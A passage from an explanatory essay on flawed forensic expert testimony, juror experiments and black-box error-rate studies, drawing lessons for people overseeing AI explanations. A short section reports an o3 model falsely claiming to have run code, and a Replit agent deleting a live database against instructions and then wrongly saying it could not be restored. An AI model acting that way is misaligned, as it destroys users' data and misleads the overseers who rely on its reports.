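$$\frac{1}{100}\times\frac{1}{100}=\frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

No one had collected the data needed for either figure. Multiplying them is also valid only if the two matches are independent, but a person with dark hair on their head may well have dark pubic hair too. If everyone who matched on one hair also matched on the other, the combined figure would still be 1 in 100. The science could support only the conclusion that the hairs looked similar.

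Defence lawyers rarely questioned the invalid claims in cross-examination, which is supposed to expose such mistakes, and they rarely had experts of their own. At Perry Mitchell's trial, the expert said that 35% of people had the relevant blood type and then halved the figure because the source was a man. The defence lawyer asked why the percentage should be different for men. "[T]here is a difference in regard to semen," the expert replied. This was wrong, since 35% of men have that blood type, the same proportion as women, but a lawyer could hardly have shown this on the spot without a textbook. In the few cases where the defence did challenge invalid testimony, judges seldom provided relief.

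Some of the testimony may have been dishonest. At Stephan Cowans's trial, a Boston police examiner testified that a thumbprint on a mug was Cowans's. Outside auditors later concluded that the examiner had realised before the trial that it wasn't. Green, by contrast, seems to have believed his match was correct. Jurors would have had no obvious way to tell a sincere mistake from a lie.

The 60% figure comes from a sample in which every defendant was innocent and most stood trial for rape in the 1980s, because those cases left semen that laboratories could test later, so it doesn't show how much forensic testimony is invalid overall. Garrett and Neufeld also don't claim that the testimony caused the convictions. Most juries had heard other evidence, often from an eyewitness, and in 55 of the trials jurors convicted an innocent person although all the forensic testimony was valid. The coding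 also deserves some caution, because Neufeld co-founded the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, and both men knew how each case had ended when they judged the testimony. They did put the transcripts online for others to check.

### Bite marks

Four of the six bite-mark cases in Garrett and Neufeld's study involved invalid testimony, though six cases are too few for a meaningful percentage. At Ray Krone's murder trial in Arizona, a dentist showed the jury a video of a mould of Krone's teeth held against the marks on the victim's body, and said "that tooth caused that injury". The dentist explained that a tooth can be in about 150 positions, so two teeth would give 150 times 150 possibilities, "Maybe 1200 or something like that." The correct product is 22,500. Even that number would describe only how much teeth vary, and the harder problem is that skin stretches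 and records their shape badly.

A National Academy of Sciences committee found in 2009 that no scientific studies supported the assumption that bite marks hold enough detail to identify a person. In a 1999 exercise, examiners compared four bite marks with seven sets of teeth, and by one calculation the false-positive rate was 63.5%. Yet the professional guidelines let dentists tell a court that they had "no doubt" who the biter was.

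Krone received a death sentence. The bite-mark testimony very probably did matter here, because Arizona's supreme court later said that without the bite marks there would likely have been no case to put to a jury.

At Roy Brown's trial in New York, a defence expert pointed out that the bite marks showed six upper teeth where Brown had only four. The prosecution's dentist called the differences "[i]nconsistent but explainably so", much as Green had explained away the upper left of the fingerprint. The jury convicted Brown.

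In both cases, another dentist had already told the authorities that the marks didn't fit the defendant, and the defence never learned of it. Agreement among experts is weak evidence when one side decides which experts the jury will hear. Krone's jurors heard two dentists agree on a match but didn't know that the police had first consulted a third, who thought the match was clearly wrong.

### The FBI's review of hair testimony

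The FBI's review of its own hair comparisons avoids part of the selection problem because it started from cases in which FBI examiners had linked a defendant to a crime by hair, whether or not the defendant was later shown to be innocent. By April 2015, the review had found erroneous statements in 257 of 268 trials with such testimony (96%), according to the Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony*. It found errors in 33 of the 35 capital cases, and nine defendants in those 35 cases had already been executed. *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2018 update that put the share at 93% of 484 cases.

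Examiners made three kinds of error. They stated or implied that a hair came from one person and nobody else, put a probability on the match, or cited their long experience as support for it. Wisconsin Watch's *Hair analysis* (2017) explains that hairs are not distinctive enough under a microscope to single out one person. An examiner could properly say that a hair was consistent with the defendant's, but this leaves open how many other people's hair it was also consistent with.

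The 96% is the share of trials in which an examiner overstated the evidence, and many of the hairs may still have come from the defendants. It is much higher than the 38% of hair cases in which Garrett and Neufeld found invalid testimony, partly because they included trials in which the forensic evidence didn't point to the defendant, and they didn't count the word "match" as invalid if the expert claimed nothing more.

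More careful wording might not have protected defendants much. Kirk Odom went to prison for a 1981 rape after the victim identified him and an FBI specialist testified that a hair on her nightgown was consistent with his. Tucker (2015) recounts in *FBI hair analysis problems reveal limits of forensic science* that DNA tests some 30 years later showed the hair wasn't his. Cole and colleagues count at least 129 people wrongly convicted at least partly on hair comparisons, and argue that testimony within the FBI's approved limits did as much damage as testimony outside them. Since they looked only at exonerations, they can show that cautious testimony contributed to false convictions, but not how often it misled juries compared with bolder testimony.

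### AI systems that misreport their own actions

Claude's schoolbook account of how it added 36 and 59 was false, but researchers needed special tools for examining the network to find that out. Claims about what a system did outside itself are easier to check. In April 2025 the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model often claimed to have run code to get its answers, although it had no tool for doing so. When a user asked for details, the model once claimed to have used a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT, which made the story more vivid but no more likely to be true.

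In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the live database. By Lemkin's account, the agent then said the data could not be restored. He tried the restore function anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable.

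People publicise such incidents because they are striking, so, like the exonerations, they can't be used to estimate an error rate. They do show the importance of a check that doesn't rely on the explanation. Lemkin could try the restore function, whereas Dotson waited about ten years for a DNA test to clear his name. The agent also explained that it had deleted the data because it "panicked". News reports repeated this widely, but Lemkin had no similar way to check whether it was true.

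## Experiments on what makes an expert's explanation convincing

Nobody can tell whether the video, the dentist's certainty or the talk of tooth positions did most to convince Ray Krone's jurors. In experiments, researchers can separate such influences by changing only one feature of an explanation and comparing people's judgments. Psychologists have done this with explanations of scientific findings and with expert testimony at mock trials, where volunteers act as jurors.

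### The feeling of understanding

People often accept an argument because they feel that they understand it. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that this feeling can be badly wrong, even about everyday objects such as zippers and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes Rozenblit and Keil's method. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 things. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step account of how the thing works, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower.

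People overestimate how well they understand the way things work, which Rozenblit and Keil called the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Later researchers calculated from two of the original experiments that the effect was 0.49 standard deviations. It was larger for mechanisms than for capital cities, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. One proposed reason is that people mistake knowing what a zipper does for knowing how it works. Even graduates overestimate how well they can explain topics from their own field.

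People also tend to give lower ratings the second time they answer a question, even if nothing has happened in between. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) therefore included a group that explained nothing in two of its three experiments, which had 240, 327 and 264 participants. Trying to explain something still lowered people's ratings of how well they understood it, although more people may have dropped out of the explaining groups, which makes the comparison less reliable. It also lowered their ratings for things they hadn't tried to explain. For example, people thought they knew less about how snow forms after trying to explain how a zipper works.

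An overseer could check their understanding by putting the AI's explanation aside and trying to reconstruct the argument. But if failing to explain a zipper also makes people doubt what they know about snow, at least part of the drop is a general loss of confidence. The check could then raise the overseer's threshold for accepting any explanation, good or bad, without helping them tell the two apart.

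Failing to explain a topic could make an overseer more dependent on experts. Meyers and colleagues asked people to explain how trade with China affects the American economy. Those who failed changed their opinions more after learning what economists thought than after learning that members of the public thought the same thing. This also happened when the failed explanation was about helicopters.

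### Irrelevant neuroscience

In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues studied how people judge explanations. One of their 18 examples was the "curse of knowledge": people who know that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking the point of view of someone who knows less. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Some participants also read that brain scans linked the effect to frontal lobe circuits "known to be involved in self-knowledge", a detail that adds nothing to either explanation.

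*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results of Weisberg's team, who tested 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and students, but not to the experts, who liked the good explanations less when they included it.

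Väth and colleagues ran their own version of the experiment online with 430 people, who gave 1,624 ratings. The neuroscience again raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. Unlike Weisberg's team, they found no clear sign that it helped bad explanations more than good ones. If it helps both equally, it makes people easier to satisfy in general but no worse at telling good explanations from bad ones.

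On a scale from −3 to 3, the good explanations averaged only 0.89, and the bad ones averaged 0.20 even though they explained nothing. Experts distinguished good explanations from bad ones no more clearly than novices did. Väth and colleagues had fewer than the 1,000 participants they had hoped for, so they could have missed a modest advantage for experts.

They also report results from a classroom exercise, run over 14 years, in which 887 German students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge. The students gave the highest ratings to the good explanation *without* neuroscience. Results varied so much from year to year that this pattern became clear only after about 400 students took part, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on an experiment with 22 participants.

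In *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, Bennett and McLaughlin (2023) combined 60 experiments with 13,088 participants to produce the best estimate of the overall effect. Adding irrelevant neuroscience to an explanation raised people's ratings of it by a quarter of a standard deviation on average. This means that a random person who rates an explanation with the neuroscience will give it a higher rating than a random person who rates it without about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The true average is probably smaller, since they found signs that researchers had published positive results more readily than negative ones. The effect also varied so much between experiments that they estimated a new one could plausibly find anything from a small effect in the opposite direction (−0.22 standard deviations) to a large positive one (0.72).

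Adding neuroscience to an explanation had a stronger effect when people rated their satisfaction or their own understanding than when they rated how convincing something was or gave a verdict as mock jurors. Bennett and McLaughlin add in a short summary of the work, *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy* (2023), that the neuroscience doesn't change how much people objectively understand. Pictures had less effect than text. Michael et al. (2013) repeated a well-known experiment on brain images ten times, combined the results with the original data, and found that adding a brain image to an article had little or no influence on whether readers agreed with its conclusions.

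*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists other features, besides neuroscience, that earlier research found make an explanation more satisfying without making it more accurate, including greater length, more causes and an empty label for the thing to be explained. The reader's opinions matter too. In Scurich and Shniderman (2014), *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, participants who read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study thought the study was sound when its result agreed with what they already believed, and criticised the identical study when it didn't. An overseer who already expects the AI's answer to be right may likewise accept a weak explanation for it.

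### Experience, testing and technology

Jurors usually can't assess a fingerprint comparison themselves. In *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness*, Koehler, Saks and colleagues (2016) studied what jurors rely on instead. They varied whether the examiner's method had been scientifically tested, how experienced the examiner was, and how sophisticated the technology was. Each feature had two versions, which made eight versions of the testimony.

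Palo Alto University's *Experience Trumps Science in Influencing Jurors* describes two experiments. In the first, people online read a summary, about 700 words long, of either a sexual assault case with bite mark evidence or an attempted murder case with fingerprint evidence. In the second, jurors and other adults eligible for jury service watched a film of the fingerprint trial, based on a transcript of about 7,500 words, then deliberated in groups.

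| Feature of the testimony | Written summary, online | Filmed trial with deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| More experienced examiner | Evidence seemed stronger, guilt more likely | Evidence seemed stronger |
| Scientifically tested method | Evidence seemed stronger, no effect on guilt | No effect |
| More sophisticated technology | No effect | No effect |

Experience was the feature that consistently persuaded people, but Koehler and colleagues point out that it is a poor predictor of accuracy in forensic science and elsewhere. John Massey had 35 years of experience when he confirmed the false fingerprint match to Brandon Mayfield. Experience is a better guide in car repair, because mechanics learn which repairs failed, while fingerprint examiners seldom find out that a match was wrong.

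The experiments can't show what about the experienced examiner impressed people, because Koehler and colleagues changed several things together, including training, the number of cases and the number of court appearances. The effect on verdicts is also uncertain. Martin and Moore (2018), in *Study of Juror Judgments*, summarise a series of filmed mock trials run by Nicholas Schweitzer, one of Koehler's co-authors, in which the examiner's experience impressed jurors but didn't seem to change whether they voted to convict.

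Koehler and colleagues suggest that testing made no difference to people who watched the film because people already believe that fingerprint analysis works if the right person does it. This can't be the whole explanation, since testing did make a difference to online participants who read about a fingerprint. The film was based on a text ten times as long as the one they read, so viewers may have overlooked the information about testing. If that is the reason, courts could fix the problem by making the information more prominent.

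### Match wording and admissions of error

After the National Academy of Sciences criticised forensic science in 2009, many reformers wanted examiners to choose their words more carefully. In *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence*, Garrett and Mitchell (2013) tested whether an examiner's wording affects how people judge a case. They recruited 1,252 people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and told them about a masked robber at a convenience store. The police had arrested someone nearby, but the clerk couldn't identify the robber. Fifteen of the 16 groups also read a fingerprint examiner's testimony, much of it based on real trials and professional guidelines. Participants then rated how likely the defendant was to be the robber, from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely), and estimated the probability that the defendant had left fingerprints at the scene. The table gives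 some of the averages.

| Testimony about the print | Robber? (1–7) | Left prints? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | – |
| It "matched" the defendant's thumb | 4.54 | 64% |
| Same source, with a 1 in 10⁸⁶ chance of two people sharing a print | 4.57 | 67% |
| It was the defendant's, but possibly someone else's | 3.50 | 49% |
| Inconclusive | 3.03 | 38% |
| Not the defendant's left thumb | 3.06 | 42% |

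The simplest claim of a match worked as well as the most extravagant one. Across all the groups, plain matches averaged 4.38 and embellished ones 4.45, a difference that could easily be chance. Garrett and Mitchell think people sort testimony into "match" and "no match" and pay little attention to the rest. About 93% of participants believed everyone's fingerprints are unique, so they may have thought a match was conclusive. But even if no two fingers are alike, an examiner can confuse two blurred prints.

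Conceding that the print might be someone else's sharply lowered the rating, to 3.50, which was not clearly different from the rating with no fingerprint evidence.

In a second experiment, with 689 Americans, the print was on the robber's gun, so the defendant couldn't have left it while shopping. Garrett and Mitchell varied the strength of the match wording and whether the examiner first described the standard procedure for comparing prints. They also varied what the examiner said about mistakes. Some participants read that the examiner had never made one and that the chance of a wrong match was "infinitesimal". Others read that examiners sometimes make mistakes and that the print might not be the defendant's. The average rating was 5.41 when the examiner denied ever making a mistake, 4.91 when the examiner admitted that mistakes happen, and 3.30 when the case included no fingerprint evidence.

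Every examiner in this experiment either denied or admitted the risk, so the gap between 5.41 and 4.91 could mean that the denial was persuasive or that the admission was damaging. The first experiment suggests that the admission was damaging, because embellishing a match there didn't help. In this experiment, stronger match wording again left the guilt ratings unchanged, but it made people slightly surer of them (3.63 instead of 3.50 on a five-point scale), even though nothing else about the evidence had changed.

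Describing the procedure had no reliable effect by itself, but it may have reduced the effect of the admission. On average across the groups in Garrett and Mitchell's results, the admission lowered the guilt rating by 0.67 points when the examiner hadn't described the procedure and by 0.33 when the examiner had. This difference fell just short of statistical significance, so the experiment needs repeating. The difference would be worrying if confirmed, because knowing that examiners follow four steps called analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification doesn't tell a juror how often examiners are wrong.

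An examiner's admission that a mistake is possible isn't very informative, because any honest examiner would have to make it, whether they err once in 20 comparisons or once in 20,000. Jurors who mark examiners down for admitting this will favor boastful examiners over candid ones, which gives witnesses an incentive to deny that they could be wrong.

Admitting possible error also had mixed effects in other experiments. Martin and Moore report that in Schweitzer's filmed trials, such admissions weakened bite-mark evidence but made fingerprint evidence more credible. Perhaps jurors who already trust a method take the admission as a sign of honesty. The apparent doubts in a language model's reasoning trace might work the same way, and they too are weak evidence of how often the model is wrong.

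It is also unclear whether drawing out the weaknesses in cross-examination helps. Garrett and Mitchell found that an admission did at least as much damage in cross-examination as when the examiner volunteered it. But they describe an earlier experiment by Koehler on shoe prints, in which an admission made the expert less persuasive only if the expert volunteered it. Another fingerprint experiment, *Certainty & Uncertainty in Reporting Fingerprint Evidence*, found that cross-examination had no effect. It also found that people gave less weight to a weaker but more scientifically justifiable conclusion than to a claim that the defendant was the source. Making that claim stronger or milder made no difference. So more careful language can lead people to give the evidence less weight if it changes the conclusion itself.

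### What jurors do with accuracy figures

A test score could tell jurors much more than a vague admission of fallibility. Mitchell and Garrett (2019), in *The impact of proficiency testing information and error aversions*, gave a nationally representative sample of American adults an examiner's result on a *proficiency test*, in which examiners compare prints whose true source the testers know. The better the examiner's performance, the more weight people gave to the match, which affected their judgments of guilt. People who heard nothing about proficiency gave the match about as much weight as people who heard that the examiner was highly proficient, so they were in effect assuming that the examiner was very good.

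It made no difference which kind of mistake the examiner had made on the test, though it should have. Suppose two examiners each compare 100 pairs of prints from the same finger and 100 pairs from different fingers, and each makes 20 mistakes. The first misses 19 true matches and declares one false match. The second misses one true match and declares 19 false ones. When they declare a match, the likelihood ratios are

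$$\frac{81/100}{1/100}=81\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{99/100}{19/100}\approx5.2$$

So although both examiners were 90% correct, the first gives strong evidence and the second fairly weak evidence. A juror who looks only at the total number of mistakes will miss this difference.

*Juror Appraisals of Forensic Science Evidence* (Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett, 2020) reports two experiments in which 1,398 and 1,420 people read a trial transcript. The main evidence was a bite mark on the victim's arm or a fingerprint on the robber's gun. Some participants read that the examiner had made no mistakes in the past year on blind tests, which examiners believe are real casework. Others read that the examiner had made six mistakes, claimed to be highly proficient without any proof, or didn't mention proficiency.

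The examiner with six mistakes won fewer convictions than the others in both experiments, but 65% of the participants who heard this examiner in the first experiment still voted to convict, as did 71% in the second. In the first experiment, the examiner with a perfect record won no more convictions than the one who didn't mention proficiency, as one would expect if people assume high proficiency anyway. In the second, the perfect record did win more convictions and helped the examiner withstand cross-examination, so people don't always assume that an examiner who doesn't mention proficiency has a perfect record.

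The scores changed what people thought of the examiner but not what they thought of the method. This is sensible if a bad score reflects one careless person, but it is a mistake if the method itself is at fault, as it seems to be with bite marks, because people won't count the bad score against the next examiner who uses the method.

Crozier and colleagues warn that laboratories could gain an advantage by disclosing only their high scores. Jurors make this easier because they tend to assume that examiners are good, so a laboratory with poor results can stay silent. Jurors would be safer treating silence as a bad sign, but they can hardly do that unless they know the laboratory had results to disclose.

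Courts could also give jurors an error rate for the method as a whole. In *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020) asked 900 people for a verdict in a robbery case where the only evidence linking the defendant to the crime was either a fingerprint or a voice comparison. The expert either declared a definite match or gave a likelihood ratio, and the jury instructions sometimes included an error rate.

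When the expert declared a definite fingerprint match, hearing the error rate led more people to acquit. It didn't reduce guilty verdicts when the fingerprint expert gave a likelihood ratio, and it made little difference for voice evidence, which people trusted less to begin with. Error rates seem to have the most effect when people initially overestimate how reliable the evidence is. Distrust of voice comparison could also be a problem, since jurors might undervalue a new method that has passed better tests than an old one.

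Whether people were right to ignore the error rate when they had a likelihood ratio depends on how the expert calculated the ratio. Suppose an expert reports a ratio of 1,000 because only 1 person in 1,000 has a print that would look this similar, and examiners also mistakenly declare a match in 1% of comparisons between different people. If the print came from someone else, the expert could have reported a match because of a real similarity or because of a mistake. Assuming that the expert never misses a true match, the ratio for the reported match is

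$$\frac{1}{0.001+0.999\times0.01}\approx91$$

The risk of a mistake matters far more here than the rarity of the print, and ignoring it makes the evidence look 11 times as strong as it is. But if the ratio comes from testing the whole procedure on known pairs, like the voice comparisons Durán and colleagues describe, it already accounts for mistakes, and lowering it for the error rate would count them twice. Jurors would need someone to tell them which kind of ratio they have.

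### Rebuttal experts

The defence can also call its own expert, though it rarely did in the trials that Garrett and Neufeld studied. Mitchell and Garrett (2021), in *Battling to a draw*, tested three kinds of rebuttal on 1,716 adults eligible for jury service. One defence expert explained in general terms how fingerprint comparison can go wrong. Another said that the print in this case was too poor to compare with anyone's. A third had compared it and concluded that it wasn't the defendant's. All three changed how people saw the prosecution's evidence, and the two that offered a new conclusion about the print worked best.

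This is encouraging for defendants when the prosecution's expert is wrong, but a confident rebuttal could also lead jurors to discount a correct match. Unless experts rebut wrong matches more often or more convincingly than correct ones, hearing from both sides will make jurors more reluctant to convict without making them better at telling correct matches from wrong ones. Jurors can at least compare general warnings about error with published test results.

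The rebuttals' success also depended on whether participants worried more about convicting the innocent or acquitting the guilty. Such worries can reasonably affect the verdict, but they shouldn't affect how likely it seems that the defendant left the print. Yet in Garrett and Mitchell's second experiment, people who cared more about false convictions gave slightly lower estimates of that probability. They may have let how bad a mistake would be influence how likely they thought a mistake was, or perhaps people who distrust the police tend both to worry about false convictions and to doubt fingerprint evidence.

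### What mock trials can and can't show

Random assignment makes the groups similar, so differences in their average judgments must come from the testimony or from chance. The experiments show fairly clearly that an examiner's experience impresses lay people, although it is a poor guide to accuracy, and that a plain statement of how well the examiner performed on a test can change their verdicts. Lay people therefore aren't hopelessly credulous.

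It is harder to say how much any of this would matter in a courtroom. Most participants read a few paragraphs about a fictional defendant and gave a verdict, sometimes for less than a dollar. In Garrett and Mitchell's first experiment, participants didn't give a verdict, and about 40% of them lived in India. At a real trial, the witness's manner, the lawyers and the other evidence might overwhelm the effect of one sentence about error rates. Or jurors might pay more attention to that sentence because someone could go to prison.

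Filmed trials with deliberation resemble real trials more closely. In Koehler and colleagues' film experiment, deliberation mostly left jurors' views of the evidence unchanged, but it changed the verdicts of nearly one in five, almost always from guilty to not guilty. In another of Schweitzer's filmed trials, possible evidence of innocence influenced jurors little at first and more after they deliberated. An experiment that stops before deliberation may therefore overestimate how often a persuasive expert leads to a conviction.

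The most serious limitation is that mock trials have no correct verdict, because the robbery is fictional. A fall in convictions could therefore mean that jurors have become more accurate or merely more cautious. The neuroscience experiments are better in this respect, because the researchers wrote half of the explanations to be bad. To test whether jurors can tell right matches from wrong ones, researchers could show them reports that real examiners had written about prints of known origin, including some wrong matches, and give only half of the jurors the examiners' test scores. If the scores help, the jurors who see them should reject more of the wrong matches without rejecting more of the right ones.

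Without an experiment that counts examiners' false matches, we can't be certain that jurors overrate fingerprints. Nearly everyone in Garrett and Mitchell's experiments believed that fingerprints are unique, but those who heard that a print "matched" put the probability that the defendant had left prints at the scene at only 64%. In the second experiment, even people who heard that the examiner had never made a mistake put it at only 76%. If examiners almost never declare a false match, these people were too sceptical, at least about the prints.

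## Black-box studies and blind tests of forensic examiners

In two large tests, fingerprint examiners declared a match in only one or two of every 1,000 comparisons of prints from different fingers. That error rate is low, but far higher than the 1 in 5.5 million that mock jurors guessed in a survey by Koehler. The tests were *black-box studies*, in which researchers give many examiners samples of known origin and score their conclusions without examining how they reached them. Forensic scientists and their critics still disagree about how far the scores apply to real cases.

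### Foundational validity and validity as applied

In 2015 President Obama asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of leading scientists and engineers, what more scientists could do to make forensic evidence trustworthy. PCAST's 2016 report, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, separated whether a method works from whether an examiner used it properly.

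A method has *foundational validity* if studies have shown that examiners who use it reach correct answers, agree with one another, and give the same answer when they repeat a comparison, all often enough for the intended purpose. It has *validity as applied* in a particular case if the examiner is able to use the method, used it properly, and claims no more for the result than the studies support. Rule 702 makes a similar distinction between a reliable method and its reliable application. Fingerprint comparison can have foundational validity even though the FBI applied it badly to Brandon Mayfield's print.

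Some methods, such as the standard DNA analysis of one person's blood, follow a precise protocol, so scientists can measure how accurate each step is. A fingerprint match rests on the examiner's judgment, which nobody can inspect directly. PCAST therefore treated that judgment as a black box, which researchers can validate only by giving many examiners problems with known answers and counting the mistakes.

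Jurors need two figures to weigh an examiner's declared match. The *false positive rate* is the share of different-source pairs that examiners call a match, and *sensitivity* is the share of same-source pairs that they call a match. Sensitivity divided by the false positive rate is the likelihood ratio of a declared match. Without both figures, a juror can see that two prints look alike but can't tell how strongly the resemblance supports a common source.

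PCAST held that nothing can substitute for testing. Experience does bring skill (in an Australian experiment, 37 fingerprint experts did much better than 37 novices), but it can't show how often experts are wrong. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of 1 in 11 million because the FBI knew of one mistake in 11 million identifications. That rate is correct only if every mistake was discovered. Certificates and codes of ethics can't show that a method is valid either, since pseudosciences have them too.

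Fingerprint comparison and simple DNA analysis met these standards. Firearms examination fell short because PCAST found only one suitable study of it. PCAST found no suitable studies of bite mark analysis or of matching shoeprints to individual shoes.

### The dispute over PCAST's standards

The FBI objected on the day the report came out, accusing PCAST of inventing its own criteria, applying them inconsistently and overlooking "numerous published research studies" that seemed to meet them. It also complained that PCAST relied on proficiency tests, which the National Academy of Sciences had recommended for checking individual examiners, not for finding error rates. But PCAST had made the same distinction. It wanted black-box studies to measure a method's error rate and proficiency tests to measure an examiner's ability.

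PCAST asked its critics to send the missing studies. In an addendum, PCAST (2017) reported that 26 parties had responded and cited more than 400 papers, most of which it had already reviewed. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, eventually said that it had no further studies to offer. Many forensic organisations still thought that a method could be valid without such tests, but none proposed another way to show that it was. Much of the existing research covers other topics, such as lifting prints from surfaces or searching databases. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* points out that this work is less relevant to whether examiners' decisions are right.

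Mark Perlin, a developer of DNA software, told PCAST that the software didn't need testing because its mathematics made it impossible to implicate the wrong person. PCAST replied that the mathematics rests on assumptions about DNA samples that could be false. Perlin's program and a competitor's had recently given different results on whether a murder defendant had contributed about 1% of the DNA in a sample. Both programs calculated likelihood ratios, so a juror who knew that likelihood ratios are sound still couldn't have known from that which program to believe.

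Some years later, after several courts had cited PCAST when limiting firearms testimony, the Department of Justice published a longer reply. It argued first that examiners compare patterns by eye rather than measuring them, so standards from the science of measurement don't apply. This seems beside the point, because judgements made by eye can still be tested. Anyone can test a wine taster who claims to recognise vineyards by pouring wine from known bottles and counting the mistakes.

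The Department also argued that no authority requires every validation study to meet PCAST's six criteria, which include a large sample, a plan fixed in advance and researchers with no stake in the result. This argument is stronger, because PCAST relied heavily on the FBI's fingerprint study while admitting that it lacked independent researchers. That supports the FBI's complaint about inconsistency. It also suggests that a study can be useful without meeting all six criteria, although a reader should trust it less for each one it misses.

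The Department's best argument is that error rates from a study don't carry over to a courtroom, because they depend on how clear the prints are, who examines them and whether a second examiner checks the result. An average over many examiners and prints is a poor guide to how one examiner will do with one smudged print. But the Department also cites about 20 firearms studies as a sign that examiners are very accurate, and its argument applies equally to low error rates. Withholding the figures wouldn't make jurors more cautious, since many of them already assume that mistakes hardly ever happen. It would be better to test examiners under the conditions of the case, as Morrison and colleagues propose.

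### What fingerprint examiners got right and wrong

The FBI commissioned research after the Mayfield mistake. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) tested 169 examiners, giving each about 100 fingerprint pairs from a pool of 744. To make the different-finger pairs difficult, the researchers searched a database of more than 58 million people for prints that resembled those they had collected. A similar search had led the FBI to Mayfield.

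Examiners declared a match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons between different fingers (0.1%) and wrongly excluded 7.5% of pairs from the same finger. Only five examiners made a false match, but 85% made at least one false exclusion. This is partly because examiners consider false matches worse and therefore demand more evidence for a match. Their caution helps someone deciding whether to convict, but not a detective who rules out a suspect because of an exclusion.

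The five examiners who made the six false matches mostly didn't realise they were at risk of error. They rated only two of the comparisons as difficult, and at least three of the examiners were certified. Six errors are too few to establish a pattern, but neither the examiners' confidence nor their certification would have revealed these errors.

No two examiners made the same false match. On one pair, 1 of 30 examiners declared a match and 24 declared an exclusion. The claim that independent re-examination caught every false positive is based on this lack of overlap. For re-examination to be independent, the second examiner must not know the first one's verdict. Laboratories would therefore have to send a mixture of matches and exclusions for checking, because if they send only matches, the second examiner already knows the verdict.

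The Justice Department suggested to PCAST that two examiners' error rates could be multiplied, so if each errs 1 time in 1,000, both would err 1 time in a million. As with Goldman's experts, this holds only if the examiners' mistakes are independent, and a misleading pair of prints may lead both to the same mistake.

In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) also retested 72 of the examiners about seven months later. The examiners repeated 89% of their matches and 90% of their exclusions, and most of the changed answers became inconclusive. So roughly one match in ten depended on something other than the prints, such as how cautious the examiner felt that day.

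A second large study in 2022 used a newer and larger FBI database that could supply even more similar prints. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, analysed its 14,224 responses from 156 examiners.

| Examiner's answer | Same finger | Different fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
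| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Print not good enough to compare | 15.8% | 17.2% |

The likelihood ratio of a declared match was 62.6 divided by 0.2, or roughly 300. An exclusion was about 17 times as likely if the prints came from different fingers. An inconclusive answer was only slightly more common when the prints came from the same finger, so it was almost neutral as evidence.

The ratio of 300 is an average that may describe very few examiners, because one participant made most of the false matches. A match declared by any of the others was therefore at least twice as strong as the average, and one declared by that participant was much weaker. A court that knows only the average can't tell which kind of examiner is testifying, which is why PCAST wanted proficiency tests as well as black-box studies.

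Again, other examiners repeated none of the false matches, but they did repeat 15% of the false exclusions. Examiners' mistakes are therefore not fully independent, and multiplying their error rates would overstate the value of a second opinion.

### How often a declared match is wrong

A false positive rate of 0.1% doesn't mean that 0.1% of declared matches are wrong. Even the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, made this mistake in its history of the 2011 study, where it explained the 0.1% as one wrong match in every 1,000 declared. In the study, 99.8% of declared matches were right, so about 2 in 1,000 were wrong.

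The two figures were close only because the study included many pairs from the same finger. Suppose examiners with the 2022 error rates compare 10,000 pairs. If half come from the same finger, they declare about 3,130 correct matches and 10 false ones, so 0.3% of their matches are wrong. If only 100 pairs come from the same finger, they declare about 63 correct matches and 20 false ones, so 24% are wrong. The second case is more like checking long lists of computer-selected candidates when the culprit usually isn't in the database.

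In 2002 the FBI used DNA to check hairs that its examiners had found indistinguishable under the microscope in real cases, and 11% came from different people. PCAST called this a high error rate, but it is the share of declared matches that were wrong, not a false positive rate. It depends on how often the police had the right suspect as well as on how good the examiners were. If most suspects were guilty, even a poor method would produce mostly correct matches.

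### From 0.1% to "as high as" 1 in 306

PCAST thought jurors should hear that the false positive rate in the 2011 study could be as high as 1 in 306. This is more than twice the rate the study found (6 in 4,083, or 0.15% before rounding), though both figures are based on the same six mistakes.

PCAST first removed 455 comparisons that examiners had found inconclusive, on the ground that evidence against a defendant normally comes from a definite conclusion. This left 3,628 comparisons:

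$$\frac{6}{3628}\approx0.17\%\approx\frac{1}{604}$$

It then allowed for luck. Examiners whose true error rate was somewhat higher could have made only six mistakes in this particular test. PCAST looked for the rate p at which six or fewer mistakes would happen just 5% of the time:

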